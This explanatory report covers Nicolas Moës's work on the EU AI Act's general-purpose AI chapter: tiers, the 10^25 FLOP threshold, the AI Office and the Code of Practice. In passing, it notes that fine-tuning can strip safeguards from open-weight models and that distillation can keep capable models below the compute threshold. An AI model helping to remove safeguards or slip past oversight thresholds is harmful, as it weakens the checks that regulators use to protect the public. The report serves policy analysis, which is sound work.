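# Nicolas Moës on the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI

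## Who is Nicolas Moës, and what are the EU's rules for general-purpose AI?

Nicolas (Nick) Moës is a Belgian economist who has worked on European AI policy since before the EU had an AI law. In Brussels, he represented The Future Society, a non-profit that researches and promotes AI governance. He directed its European work while the EU institutions negotiated the AI Act, and later became its executive director. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, became law in 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many products.

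Much of Moës's public work concerns that chapter and its enforcement. Some of the relevant texts are his own statements, some he co-wrote, and some The Future Society published without his name. The positions in the unsigned papers are the organisation's, and he may not agree with every detail.

### Career

Moës took an M.Phil. in economics at Oxford with a thesis on institutions that could resolve the tragedy of the commons in global settings. The tragedy of the commons arises when each user of a shared resource, such as a fishery, has reason to overuse it, even though everyone loses when it collapses. He returned to the idea in 2020 when discussing the race between countries to build powerful AI. Before joining The Future Society, he worked on EU technology and innovation policy at Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank. According to *Nicholas Moës*, an early profile on the website of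 the Washington think tank ITIF, his research dealt with how technology affects labour markets and social security.

Moës's biographies give few dates. He was The Future Society's Brussels representative by 18 February 2020, when he appeared under that title in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *On the Long-term Importance of Current AI Policy* (2020). He then became director for European AI governance, his title in an older OECD profile, *Nicolas Moës*.

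Moës probably became executive director early in 2024. ProPublica's *Future Society Inc*, a collection of the organisation's US tax filings, lists him as director of EU AI governance in the 2023 filing and executive director in the 2024 one. Between the two filings, the pay of Nicolas Miailhe, the co-founder and president, drops from $150,000 to $19,000. These changes fit a handover early that year but do not prove one. In August 2026 the fullest of Moës's public biographies, Foresight Institute's *Nick Moës*, still gave his title as executive director. Whether he held the post in December 2026 is unconfirmed.

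He also worked on technical standards, the documents that turn a legal word such as "robustness" into something an engineer can test. He represented Belgium on SC 42, the AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization, and on JTC 21, its counterpart at the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. That role probably ended in 2024, the date Foresight Institute gives. SCAI's *Nicolas MOES* (2025), a conference biography from April 2025, still lists it as current, but most of its wording matches his older profiles. He belongs to expert groups on AI incidents, on risk and accountability, and on AI agents at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that publishes AI principles.

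### The Future Society and its money

The Future Society's *Press Room* says the organisation exists "to align AI through better governance". It writes policy memos, meets officials and runs events. The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026) reports that the organisation's annual conference, the Athens Roundtable, brought 140 people to London in December 2025, with the OECD and UNESCO as partners.

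It also lobbies, as organisations that try to influence EU policy disclose in the EU Transparency Register. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* reproduces its entry as it stood in September 2024. The organisation declared four people who spent part of their time on EU AI rules, equivalent to two full-time posts. It mainly sought to influence the AI Act, a proposed AI liability directive, and the drafting of the voluntary code that accompanies the Act's general-purpose AI rules. LobbyFacts lists seven meetings with European commissioners' staff, though it appears to count one of them twice. Five concerned the AI Act, and three of those took place in October and November 2023, during the final negotiations on the law.

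Five donors supplied about 96% of The Future Society's 2023 budget of €1.99 million. DALHAP Investments Limited gave €750,000. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages money for other donors, gave €377,000, the Future of Life Institute €365,000, the Laidir Foundation €274,000 and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation €155,000. The Future Society declares that it represents no commercial interests, though companies and law firms are among the sponsors of the Athens Roundtable.

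No AI developer is on the list of major donors. But about 18% of the 2023 budget came from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation particularly concerned with preventing human extinction from powerful AI. The institute also produced the podcast in which Moës made his case for early policy work. He had stated his views three years before the grant, so the institute probably paid for work it already agreed with. Still, the two organisations are not independent of each other on this subject.

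The tax filings also show how The Future Society's funding changed while the AI Act went from idea to law. It took in $469,326 in 2019, two thirds of it from paid services, and $3.41 million in 2024, about 96% of it from contributions.

### The general-purpose AI chapter

Most of the AI Act regulates uses of AI. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists four levels of risk. The law bans some practices, such as social scoring. It places heavy requirements on high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs or decides who gets credit. Less risky uses face light requirements or none.

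This scheme works well enough for a product with one purpose, but it fits badly with a model that can both sort CVs and write computer viruses. The company that trains such a model cannot know everything others will do with it, and the companies that build products on it cannot see how it was made. So the Act has a separate chapter with duties for the model's provider, the company that develops it and places it on the market.

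Article 53 sets out the basic duties of providers of general-purpose AI models, regardless of how powerful their models are. A provider must keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model, and give it to regulators on request. It must give companies that build the model into their products enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rightsholders' decisions to opt out of data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models carry systemic risk.

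"Systemic risk" is the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The idea is that a flaw or dangerous ability in one such model can spread through the many products that depend on it and harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The main test for whether a model carries this risk is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

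Providers of these models have further duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The think tank interface (2025) described the chapter as the world's first binding requirements for model documentation, safety evaluations and systemic risk assessment.

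The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to any model that came onto the market on or after that day. The AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later, on 2 August 2026, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, as Gil Gasiola notes in *The GPAI Code of Practice*. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amends the AI Act, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems but did not move the August 2026 date for general-purpose models.

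### The 2020 case for starting early

None of this existed when Moës recorded the podcast. The Commission published its white paper on AI the day after the episode came out. The other guest was Jared Brown, who worked on US government affairs for the Future of Life Institute. The discussion was for people worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human beings in all areas. The host asked why such people should care about the AI policy of the time, which dealt with nearer-term problems such as biased algorithms.

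Moës's answer amounts to an argument with five premises:

1. The EU is about to write its first binding law on AI, and officials want advice.
2. That first law will constrain the laws that come after it.
3. Legislators copy text from old laws into new ones, so safety wording that gets in now may last.
4. Policymakers listen to advisers who have years of experience with them.
5. Very few people who worry about AGI are doing this work.

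He concluded that these people should go into AI policy at once, even though the laws under discussion were not about AGI.

He drew the first premise from his daily work. AI had spread into many products, Facebook's algorithms had alarmed politicians, and people who knew something about AI were getting requests for position papers. He reported that the EU intended to have legislation before the Commission's term ended, which meant within about five years.

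He based the second on path dependency, the tendency of early choices to limit later ones. He said laws are "quite sticky" and the first one "will probably shape the box in which future legislation can evolve". Brown added that governments typically return to a subject only once every five or ten years. Moës went further, saying that legislators are very unlikely to reopen the discussion at all as long as a policy benefits most people.

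Moës named robustness, corrigibility and value alignment as concerns worth writing into law early. A robust system keeps working properly in conditions its makers did not expect, a corrigible one lets people correct it or switch it off, and an aligned one pursues goals that match human values. He argued that if such wording entered a law now, legislators might copy it into the next law ten years later, even if the people who first proposed it had lost all their influence by then.

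Moës said that advisers concerned with short-term problems were already meeting policymakers every day. By the time more general AI arrived, some of them would have 10, 15 or even 20 years of experience, and a newcomer worried about safety could not "just walk in and claim authority". He doubted that there was much space left for new organisations in Brussels, where everybody seemed to know each other already. Brown was less sure, and thought that many of the players were already in place, but not all.

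Awkwardly for this argument, Moës himself said it was "still too early" to bring up AGI in the meeting rooms of Brussels. He knew of a couple of policymakers who were keen to discuss it, but he thought it politically unfeasible to put the subject forward. People who spoke only about AGI might seem irrelevant and lose the chance to gain experience. Many policymakers also saw AI more as an opportunity than as a risk, so it was a poor idea to open with pessimism. He advised helping with the problems already on the agenda and working in safety provisions that would still make sense for later systems, which he and Brown called "evergreen" provisions.

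Some readers will be a little uncomfortable that an official who asks for advice on robustness may not know the adviser has superintelligence in mind. But Moës explained the approach in public, and robustness is worth having for ordinary reasons too.

The more serious problem is within the argument itself. If the first law fixes the framework, and nobody can mention AGI while legislators are writing it, the framework will probably have no place for AGI. The argument then depends on whether general safety wording can cover AGI without naming it.

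### What happened to the argument

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 classified AI by its intended use and did not directly address general-purpose models. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament added rules for them during the negotiations. The issue became far more urgent after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the chapter on these models took its final shape at the end of 2023.

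Moës was right about the timing, since the law arrived within the Commission's term. His claim about path dependency was less accurate. The 2021 design did survive, as negotiators kept the classification by use and put the new chapter beside it. But after the Commission had written its draft, they also added the part of the Act that matters most for advanced AI, and a commercial product did more to prompt that addition than any evergreen clause. Moës was arguably talking about finished laws, which are harder to change than drafts, but the finished Act has not been very hard to change either. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, less than a year and a half after the Act entered into force. The amendments delayed the high-risk rules and added a ninth banned practice, which covers AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent. As a result, the AI Office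 can now enforce the late addition on general-purpose models, while the main requirements for high-risk systems, the core of the original proposal, do not yet apply.

The record on safety wording is better, but still limited. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, and Article 14 requires that a person be able to interrupt them, which is close to one part of corrigibility. Alignment with human intent appears only in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles. This doesn't test the claim about copying, because Moës was thinking of laws ten years away. But the evidence so far counts against relying on copying alone, because negotiators wrote the duties in Article 55 for a kind of model that the first draft had largely left out, rather than taking them from robustness clauses in an older AI law.

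The premise about experience is the strongest. By the autumn of 2023, Moës had spent nearly four years on the subject in Brussels. That autumn, The Future Society held its calls on the Act with staff of Commissioner Thierry Breton and Vice-President Věra Jourová. LobbyFacts records the dates and topic of those calls but not their effect, so they are evidence of access but not of influence. Four years is also much less than the 10 to 20 he had warned about, and some newcomers did not need years of preparation. The French AI developer Mistral, which started in 2023, was lobbying on the same chapter that autumn.

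## Which models did he want regulated, and how strictly?

In early November 2023, while developers were lobbying over the new chapter, Moës explained in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* why the law should put duties on companies that develop general-purpose models. He counted fewer than a dozen providers of very capable models, naming Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and possibly Baidu, so established European companies would be building on foreign models for some time.

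Moës said the risk arises while a provider designs and trains its model. The provider chooses the training data, and its decisions determine how biased the model is and whether it can help someone design a bioweapon. Downstream companies, which use the model or build it into products, cannot change any of this. If the law put no duties on providers, liability would fall on downstream companies by default. Moës thought this was unfair, because those companies did not cause the risk, and counterproductive, because they could not reduce it.

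### Do the risks really start with the provider?

Some risks come from the model itself. If a model can explain how to make a virus more contagious, it can do so in almost any product, and the model's provider is in the best position to fix it. Other risks depend on how the model is used. A model that slightly underrates job applications from women does little harm in a recipe app but a lot in recruitment software. France, Germany and Italy had this second kind of risk in mind when they argued, in a joint paper of 18 November 2023 reported in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, that the risks lie in applications of AI and not in the technology itself. The Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act Foundation Models From Gridlock to Go Ahead* took the more plausible view that some risks come from the use and others from the model. Moës's argument requires only that some risks come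 from the model.

His claim that downstream companies have no control is too strong. They can filter a model's answers, limit what customers may do with it, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. They can do even more with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on such models, points out that users can get around safeguards by fine-tuning, and that the developer cannot recall a model after releasing it. So a downstream company can sometimes make a model much more dangerous, but it cannot undo the provider's choice of training data, which was Moës's main concern.

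The Commission has since dealt with part of this problem in its 2025 guidelines. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that a downstream company becomes the provider of a new model if it modifies an existing one using more than a third of the original training compute. Few companies will do that much extra training. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, when the Commission drafted the rule, the AI Office assumed that no existing modification was large enough to bring a downstream company under the systemic-risk duties.

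The claim about liability mixes the question of who has duties under the AI Act with the question of who pays compensation when something goes wrong. Moës was right about the duties. The 2021 proposal placed them mainly on the company providing the finished AI system, while model developers were only expected to cooperate. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis written soon after the final deal, explains that under the Council's position of December 2022, a model provider could even escape regulation by excluding high-risk uses in its terms.

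Compensation depends on other laws and on contracts, and the default was less one-sided than he suggested. By the end of 2023, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic had promised to protect business customers against copyright claims. But the providers chose which risks to cover, and these promises didn't cover discrimination or accidents. Stanford CRFM, a university centre that studies foundation models, found that providers often have more bargaining power in contract negotiations. It also recorded that the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology businesses, wanted requirements for foundation models. So at least some of the companies Moës claimed to be defending agreed with him.

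### The 2023 blueprint

The interview explains why providers should have duties, but not which providers or how many duties. The Future Society had addressed both questions five weeks earlier in *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), a plan that lists Moës and Frank Ryan as its team members. The plan identifies seven challenges that arise mostly in general-purpose and generative AI, ranging from generalisation (a model's ability to apply what it learned to new situations) to misuse and the concentration of power.

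The blueprint separates models from the products built on them, and proposes three tiers:

- **Generative AI systems** are products such as chatbots and image generators. More than 400 providers made them, and they would face the fewest requirements.
- **Type-I models** are general-purpose models below the cutting edge. About 14 providers made them, and they would face a larger share of the requirements.
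- **Type-II models** are at the cutting edge. About 10 providers made them, and they would have to meet every requirement.

Six companies made both types of model, so the two upper tiers covered about 18 companies. The plan's main attraction is that it puts the heaviest duties on a few large developers and lighter ones on hundreds of smaller companies.

The blueprint sorts models by how general their capabilities are, on the grounds that generality predicts risk quite well. Generality is hard to measure directly, so the blueprint uses training compute as an approximation. Developers know this figure from their own records and can predict it before training because compute is a major cost. Regulators would update the measure until they had something better.

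A narrow model may be dangerous without being general, for example if it only designs toxic molecules, and a developer can spend a lot of compute on a model that performs poorly. Still, a regulator needs some way to decide which models to look at first, and a rough measure may be good enough for that.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, a December 2023 memo with no named author, calls for tougher binding requirements than those being negotiated for models trained with 10^24 FLOP. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, is the unit of training compute.

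The memo estimates the cost of complying with Article 28b, the European Parliament's proposed rules for foundation models. In the 2023 debate, "foundation model" meant much the same thing as "general-purpose AI model". Article 28b required providers to involve independent experts in testing, manage the quality of their data, and keep extensive documentation. It also required appropriate levels of "corrigibility", one of the words Moës had wanted in the law in 2020. The final duties for providers do not include the word.

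For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the memo estimates compliance costs of about €824,000, made up of €362,500 for internal evaluations, €101,162 for external ones, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. That is 1.34% of an estimated total investment of €60.7 million. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the share falls to 0.07%. The memo calls these costs "negligible".

That is fair for OpenAI or Google but too strong for a start-up. About two thirds of the €60.7 million is a year of labour costs, which the memo bases on half of OpenAI's staff spending in 2022. A company with a tenth of that wage bill would invest about €23 million, and compliance would take about 3.5% of it. The memo also assumes that developers buy their chips outright, so compliance would take an even larger share for a company that rented them. The estimate also leaves out the cost of delay, which European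 developers complained about too.

### The dispute of autumn 2023

The tiers came up in the trilogue, the closed negotiations in which the Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the text of a law. The Parliament wanted duties for every foundation model. The Council's position covered general-purpose systems only where someone might use them for a high-risk purpose. Spain, which held the Council presidency, proposed three tiers as a compromise.

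Under the Spanish plan, all foundation models would meet transparency requirements. "Very capable" ones, identified by training compute, would have further duties, including testing by vetted outsiders. The third tier would cover general-purpose systems with many users. After the session of 24 October, a deal on tiers seemed close, according to Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*

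European developers immediately objected to the details. In *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), the European AI Forum, the German developer Aleph Alpha and two smaller companies accepted tiers but rejected compute as the test for sorting models into them. They wanted to distinguish open models from closed ones instead. Under their proposal, all providers would document their models and test them internally. A provider that published its model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties. Closed models would also face outside testing before release and independent audits afterwards.

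The proposal would have placed the lightest requirements on providers of open models. It has some appeal, since outsiders can examine an open model for themselves. But they can also remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the model once it is released, so mistakes in open models are the hardest to correct.

Resistance widened on 9 November, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models at a Council working group. The Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. The three governments' joint paper of 18 November called for a code of conduct, with no sanctions at first. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which feared that regulation would stop them catching up with American and Chinese competitors, supported the governments' position.

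The objection was odd, because tiers would have put the heaviest duties mostly on those American competitors. In its December memo, The Future Society found two models above 10^25 FLOP, one from OpenAI and one probably from the American company Inflection, and eight more between 10^24 and 10^25. None of the ten came from a European company. But the start-ups had reason to worry about the future, because a company that hopes to compete with OpenAI also hopes to train models large enough for the top tier.

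On 19 November, the Commission offered a compromise that kept two tiers, used compute to identify models with systemic risk, and added codes of practice. Spain's next draft, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), put the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. A model would also enter the top tier if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. Spain described the obligations as "very limited".

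The deal of 8 December tightened the rules by lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP. But it required providers to evaluate their models using standardised methods only if the models posed systemic risk, whereas Spain's draft had required this for every general-purpose model. France, Germany and Italy got a voluntary code, but as a way for providers to show that they comply with binding duties rather than as a substitute for them.

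### What the law says

Article 51 places a model in the top tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them once its developer has used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The number of business users, an automatic trigger in Spain's draft, is now one of the factors the Commission weighs.

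Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the top tier. The provider therefore has the burden of proof for a model above the threshold, while the Commission has it for a model below.

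A rough calculation shows where the line falls. For the usual kind of language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the numbers the model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. The factor is 6 because training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

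Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. With 400 billion parameters and the same data, the figure is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold. At 15 trillion tokens, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

Providers can also estimate training compute from their hardware, and Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models* explains that the Commission accepts either method. If 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, they reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. With either method, a developer can tell before training begins whether a model will probably exceed the threshold, as the blueprint had argued.

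The law resembles the blueprint in other ways too:

| | Blueprint, September 2023 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the tiers | Generative AI systems and two types of model | General-purpose models only |
| Top tier | Cutting-edge (Type-II) models | Models with systemic risk |
| Main test | Generality of capabilities, approximated by compute | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP |
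| Duties | Increase from tier to tier | Basic duties for models in general, more for those with systemic risk |
| Updates | Compute serves until better metrics exist | The Commission can move the line and add benchmarks |

IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024) notes that the chapter leaves out systems built on the models, so the blueprint's lowest tier has no equivalent there. The bigger difference is in how many models the top tier covers. The Future Society wanted strict rules from 10^24 FLOP, which would have covered all ten models in its December count, while the law's threshold covered two.

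None of this proves that the blueprint influenced the law. The Future Society was one of several groups asking for rules like those adopted, and no source shows that its request was decisive. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* cites The Future Society only for the range of thresholds under discussion, from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP. It credits the idea of regulating by compute to the Centre for the Governance of AI, and mentions a July 2023 research paper that suggested a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker had also proposed a scheme with three layers.

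If risk arises during development, as Moës argues, a law that applies only once a model is on the market may apply too late. Spain's draft expressly excluded research and development before release. But Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases to the public.

### Is compute the right measure?

Google wanted any top tier to depend on how models perform in evaluations rather than on training compute, much as regulators crash-test cars instead of studying how the factory made them. In a paper for the negotiators, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, it asked them to imagine two models trained with the same amount of compute. One developer checks its data carefully and tests the model throughout, and the other does neither, so the models are not equally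 safe.

The example of the two developers misses the point of the threshold, which is to decide whose models need close examination, not which of them are safe. A crash-test programme also needs a rule for choosing which vehicles to test before anyone knows the results. Google conceded that evaluations were still at an early stage and had no agreed standards. It proposed leaving the details to voluntary codes, so for some time the law would have had no firm test for who was in the top tier.

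Google made a stronger argument when it said that the link between compute and capability holds only if the model's design, training method and data stay the same. In practice all three keep improving, so developers can get the same performance from less compute. Google cited Mistral 7B, a small model that did surprisingly well for its size.

Distillation makes this worse. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model picks up some of the large one's abilities with a fraction of the compute. If the small model has 8 billion parameters and learns from 2 trillion tokens, its own training takes about 10^23 FLOP by the formula above, a hundredth of the threshold. The Commission's 2025 guidelines do address distilled models, as the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge notes, but a regulator may struggle to find out where a small model's training data came from.

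Compute spent after training is a separate problem. Under the guidelines, further training by the original provider is part of the same model's life cycle. But a model can also perform better if it spends longer on each answer, or if a developer adds scaffolding, software that lets it use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. Neither adds to its training compute. In its official Q&A on the rules, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission accepts that some models below the compute threshold may pose systemic risks because of their reach, scalability or scaffolding.

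The blueprint responds to such objections that compute is available now and should be used until better metrics exist. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends thresholds on similar grounds, and recommends that regulators update them and combine them with other measures. This argument is a good reply to Google, whose alternative was not ready, and a reasonable one to Stanford CRFM, which wanted to base the top tier on a model's demonstrated impact on society, such as its number of users. Regulators can measure that impact only after release, and a model that can help design a weapon may do harm even if only one person uses it.

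But the reply works only if someone does the updating. The Commission can designate models that fall below the threshold, if it notices them. Moving the threshold is harder. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because developers can build equally capable models with less compute, but better hardware is a reason to raise it, because more developers can pass 10^25 FLOP with models that are no longer near the cutting edge.

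The Commission's guidelines still relied on the 10^25 threshold in the summer of 2025. Whether it has changed by late 2026 is unconfirmed. The blueprint doesn't settle whether the threshold should rise or fall, because it reserves the top tier for cutting-edge models but justifies the tiers by risk. A model that could help someone make a bioweapon in 2023 can still do so after newer models overtake it, and it would become less of a concern only if society's defences had improved.

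## Who did he think should check the developers, and with what powers?

Moës thought someone other than the developers should examine the models that the law identifies as the most capable.

### The argument against self-assessment

Moës spoke to The Innovator in the week of the UK's November 2023 AI Safety Summit, where governments and developers discussed the dangers of advanced models. He accused the developers of saying in public that AI carried serious risks and that they welcomed oversight, while refusing to let third parties examine their work. They argued that governments lacked the expertise, so each company should assess its own safety behind closed doors. Moës compared this to "asking students to grade their own homework".

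Moës wanted outsiders who could understand the models, cross-examine a company's evidence and stop reckless projects. He thought research into the risks was not enough. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had just proposed an international panel on AI safety modelled on the UN's climate panel. Moës called the idea too weak and compared it to studying a fire in a burning room.

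The homework comparison is right about incentives. A company that finds a dangerous ability in its own model may have to delay the release or pay for a fix, so it has a reason not to look too hard. But unlike a teacher marking homework, nobody has an answer sheet for a new AI model, and the people who know most about the model usually work for the developer. This was a serious argument for self-assessment in 2023, when few governments employed anyone who could test such a model, but it is a better argument for hiring experts and giving them access than for leaving the companies alone.

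Moës thought the companies knew about the risks. He said that technical staff from large technology companies, whom his organisation met at workshops in 2022, sincerely worried about losing control of AI or about someone using it to start a pandemic. Yet he claimed that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic refused to adopt basic policies for preventing major accidents. This was unfair to Anthropic, which had published such a policy in September 2023. But Anthropic judged for itself whether it was keeping to the policy, an arrangement Moës objected to.

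Moës said that big technology companies fund 58% of the academics who work on AI's social impact. If so, outside scrutiny looks harder, because the companies fund many of the obvious people to check them.

### The office he wanted and the one the EU built

The Future Society had published a blueprint for an EU AI Office, and Moës said the organisation's research concerned the design and powers of such a body. In the interview he mostly raised questions the negotiators still had to settle: whether the office needed to be a legal entity separate from the rest of the Commission, how it would attract talented staff, and who would pay for it. He mentioned one possible source of experts, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which the Commission created to help enforce its rules for online platforms. He also welcomed the plan for a pool of independent researchers who would check whether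 companies complied.

The EU put the AI Office inside the European Commission instead of creating a separate entity. The Commission set up the Office by its own decision in January 2024, before the Act was final, so that preparations could start early. Digital Watch's *European Commission to establish European AI Office for EU AI Act enforcement* described a draft that gave the Office its own budget line but left its autonomy under discussion. The Office now has to support AI development and adoption as well as protect people from AI's risks. It also answers to commissioners who have to think about growth and trade.

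Keeping the Office inside the Commission has one clear advantage. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Commission can fine model providers directly, whereas enforcement of the EU's data protection law depends on 27 national authorities, some of which lack staff. An independent agency could have had the same power, but the EU would first have had to pass a law to create it.

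Moës said the Office's financing had to be independent, but did not say of whom. The Office is funded from the EU budget, so it depends for money on the politicians who set that budget rather than on the companies it supervises. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the Office's budget at €46.5 million, less than half the £100 million that the UK's AI Security Institute started with.

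His worry about recruitment proved justified. In autumn 2025, the Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading developers could earn more than $1 million. The Office could hire only EU citizens, and its hiring process took so long that some candidates accepted other jobs. Transformer reported that the Office had just over 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year.

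The AI Office had 145 staff by July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Only 72 of them worked in the two teams most relevant here, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in safety. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had said these teams needed at least 200. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, which still need approval in the EU's 2027 budget.

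The pool of outside researchers exists as a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts who advise the Office and national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office also planned to spend €9.08 million on contractors to help it assess the risks of general-purpose models, as the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported.

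On paper, the Office's powers are close to what Moës wanted. They come in three steps:

1. **Information.** The Office can require a provider to hand over documents and answer questions (Article 91).
2. **Evaluation.** If the information is not enough, or the Scientific Panel warns of a systemic risk, the Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code (Article 92).
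3. **Measures.** The Office can require a provider to comply with the law or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, it can make the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).

A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be more than €9 billion.

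The second power addresses the complaint that companies mark their own homework. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them but does not require them to use outside evaluators, so companies can assess themselves and the Office has the right to check the result. How often it does so will depend on whether it has people who can carry out the checks.

### How the Code of Practice came about

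The Act leaves out much of the practical detail, such as when a company needs an outside evaluator. The Code of Practice supplies that detail while standards bodies work on technical standards (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025, *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*). So the dispute about self-assessment moved to the Code.

The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair four working groups and write the Code. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with identifying systemic risks, reducing them technically, and reducing them through company governance. Nearly 1,000 participants attended the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Providers also had their own workshop. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the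 final Code appeared in July 2025, two months after the deadline.

Moës took part in the public debate, including in a video interview for CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, but he was not one of the chairs. According to CCIA's *EU AI Act Implementation* (2024), he thought the EU needed clear, codified guidelines on safety, trustworthiness and fundamental rights, and that civil society should help write them. The Future Society promoted an opinion article on the Code in its November 2024 newsletter, but it is unconfirmed whether Moës wrote it. The organisation then published *Closing the Gap*, which made five recommendations for improving the third draft. It is also unconfirmed whether any of this changed the final wording.

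In the second draft, providers committed to using external assessors before release only in residual cases, which they would identify with a decision tree. CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* reports that companies had feared needing an outsider's approval to release a model. Organisations concerned with long-term risks still wanted mandatory assessment, as did Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of the developers Moës had criticised.

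Civil society organisations disagreed about whether the third draft was better. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thought it diluted other safeguards but made outside assessment harder to avoid. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, recalls in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* that it complained that the draft moved away from making outside evaluation the default. An industry submission, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, argued that the Code should encourage outside assessment without requiring it. The think tank interface proposed that providers use an outside assessor unless they searched for four weeks and found nobody qualified.

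The final Code came close to interface's proposal. A signatory must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk unless the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process, or the signatory searches early and finds no suitable evaluator. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of such a search.

Someone who objects to self-assessment would find this much better than the second draft. But the second exception could cover many cases, because few organisations can test the most advanced models. The provider also chooses the evaluator, who may hope for more work from the same client. The AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent evaluators should be, the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

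### Objections to the Code, and who signed it

Industry groups said the drafts were too demanding. *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, published on CCIA's policy blog, the Disruptive Competition Project, warned that regulatory overreach would put signatories at a disadvantage. The industry submission on the third draft complained of complex, inflexible provisions that went beyond the Act and took staff time away from managing risks.

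The usual reply, that the Code is voluntary, is only half convincing. A company that refuses to sign must still meet the Act's duties and show the AI Office how it does so. ALLAI, in its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), expects signatories to face fewer audits and simpler information requests, which gives companies a strong reason to sign. A better reply is that the strictest chapter, on safety and security, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Most of these companies can easily afford an outside evaluation.

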